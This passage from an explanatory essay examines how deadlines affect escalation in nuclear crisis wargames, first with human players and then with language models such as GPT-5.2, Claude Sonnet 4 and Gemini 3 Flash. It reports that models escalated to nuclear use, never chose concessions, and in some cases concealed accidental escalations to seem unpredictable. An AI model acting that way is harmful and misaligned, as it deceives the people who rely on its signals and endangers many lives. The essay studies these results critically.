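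The players thus had a reason to shorten their own time for intervention. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat becomes more believable if the side making it limits its ability to back down. A force does this when it sets its weapons to return fire automatically. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for the same reason. But if both sides use such settings, one mistaken shot can start an exchange before either commander hears about it.

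RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals between opponents, especially signals of de-escalation. An automated system might mistake a ship turning away to calm a crisis for one moving into a better firing position. Leaders could then have time to offer a way out, but the weapons would not respond to the offer.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and the evidence from the game is weak. One game cannot show whether the same players would have avoided escalation with slower weapons. The players also had no experience of a real conflict between autonomous forces, so the outcome depends heavily on what the game's designers assumed such weapons would do.

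### Language models facing a deadline

Researchers have since replaced the players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models acted more aggressively than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now long outdated, and neither is known for testing the effect of deadlines.

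In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London compared games with and without deadlines. He had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. Nine of the 21 games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though a side could win sooner.

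| Model | Wins without deadline | Wins with deadline | Average action without deadline | Average action with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. The deadline effect that attracted the most attention was largely limited to GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The other two models hardly changed their average level of escalation, and Claude lost more often with a deadline mainly because its opponent had become more aggressive.

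All three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because Payne's rules sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent errors and unauthorised acts. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Some models used the accident to appear unpredictable, although they could have explained it in their public statements. Extra turns would not have prevented a nuclear exchange between leaders who preferred to hide the mistake.

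Having no deadline did not guarantee restraint either. When Claude played itself with no deadline, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without using them. No model in any game chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

### What the deadlines measure

Payne's games show how a model behaves when it knows that the contest is about to end. Their deadlines are set in turns rather than minutes, and a model had the same opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first, so the games are not evidence about decisions made with too little time to think. In one deadline scenario, the side that held more territory on turn 15 won everything. A losing side had no later turn in which to recover, and a side that used nuclear weapons on the last turn did not face the consequences, whereas a real leader would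 face retaliation the next day.

The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while in some of those with deadlines the models were warned of an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. In one scenario, the models were told that the side striking first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of this first-strike scenario, when the deadline was not enforced. That comparison is better evidence for a deadline effect, but it covers only one model and few games.

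*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about small samples. Jensen and colleagues put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, in thousands of variations, to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked every question five times. For prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Three models chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when the prompt mentioned both a danger to the state's survival and a nuclear strike as a possible response. The study did not test deadlines, but similar wording in Payne's scenarios may explain part of the apparent deadline effect there.

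Language may matter too. All of Payne's games were in English, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested prompts in other languages. Jensen and colleagues report that it found some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) challenges Payne's results more directly. League and Dawson, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran their own crisis game with AI players on both sides. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. Payne's deadline scenarios also set clear conditions for winning, and those conditions might have mattered more than the deadline.

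League and Dawson did not replicate Payne's game exactly. Their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. Adding a version with the same story and goals but no deadline would also test Payne's main claim.

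Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how models behave. Their behavior might matter in a real crisis if they advised leaders, but it cannot show how long a human president needs to think.

### Whether faster systems give leaders more time

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the common fear that AI will cause "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. The opposing argument is that faster machines can give leaders more time, because software that detects and assesses an attack sooner leaves more of the warning for deliberation:

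time for leaders = time from detection to impact − assessment − briefing − time to carry out the order

Suppose sensors detect a missile 25 minutes before impact. If officers need 8 minutes to assess the alarm, 2 to brief the president and 3 to carry out an order, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to one minute, the president has 19. Detecting preparations for the attack a day in advance would help far more, since leaders could telephone the other side before anyone fired.

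The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how people use the saved minutes. A president might order retaliation seven minutes sooner, or rely on a quick assessment that a slower check would have corrected. An opponent who expects a faster response may also speed up its own forces. The saved time helps only if leaders wait and new information can still reach them.

None of these games tested the argument. RAND's players had faster weapons rather than earlier warning. Payne's models had different numbers of turns, and Weiner and Kütt's participants all had the same 15 minutes, according to descriptions of the study. The drone simulation supports one part of the argument, since longer camera coverage would have given a supervisor more time, but the simulation included no human who could use that time.

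Weiner and Kütt's simulation could be adapted to test whether earlier warning alone would be enough to prevent a mistaken war. Some participants could receive the warning 10 minutes before they had to decide, and others 15 or 25 minutes before. In some runs, the alarm would be false, and a message casting doubt on it would arrive 12 minutes after the warning. If participants with 25 minutes launched as often in those runs as participants with 10, earlier warning alone would not be enough.
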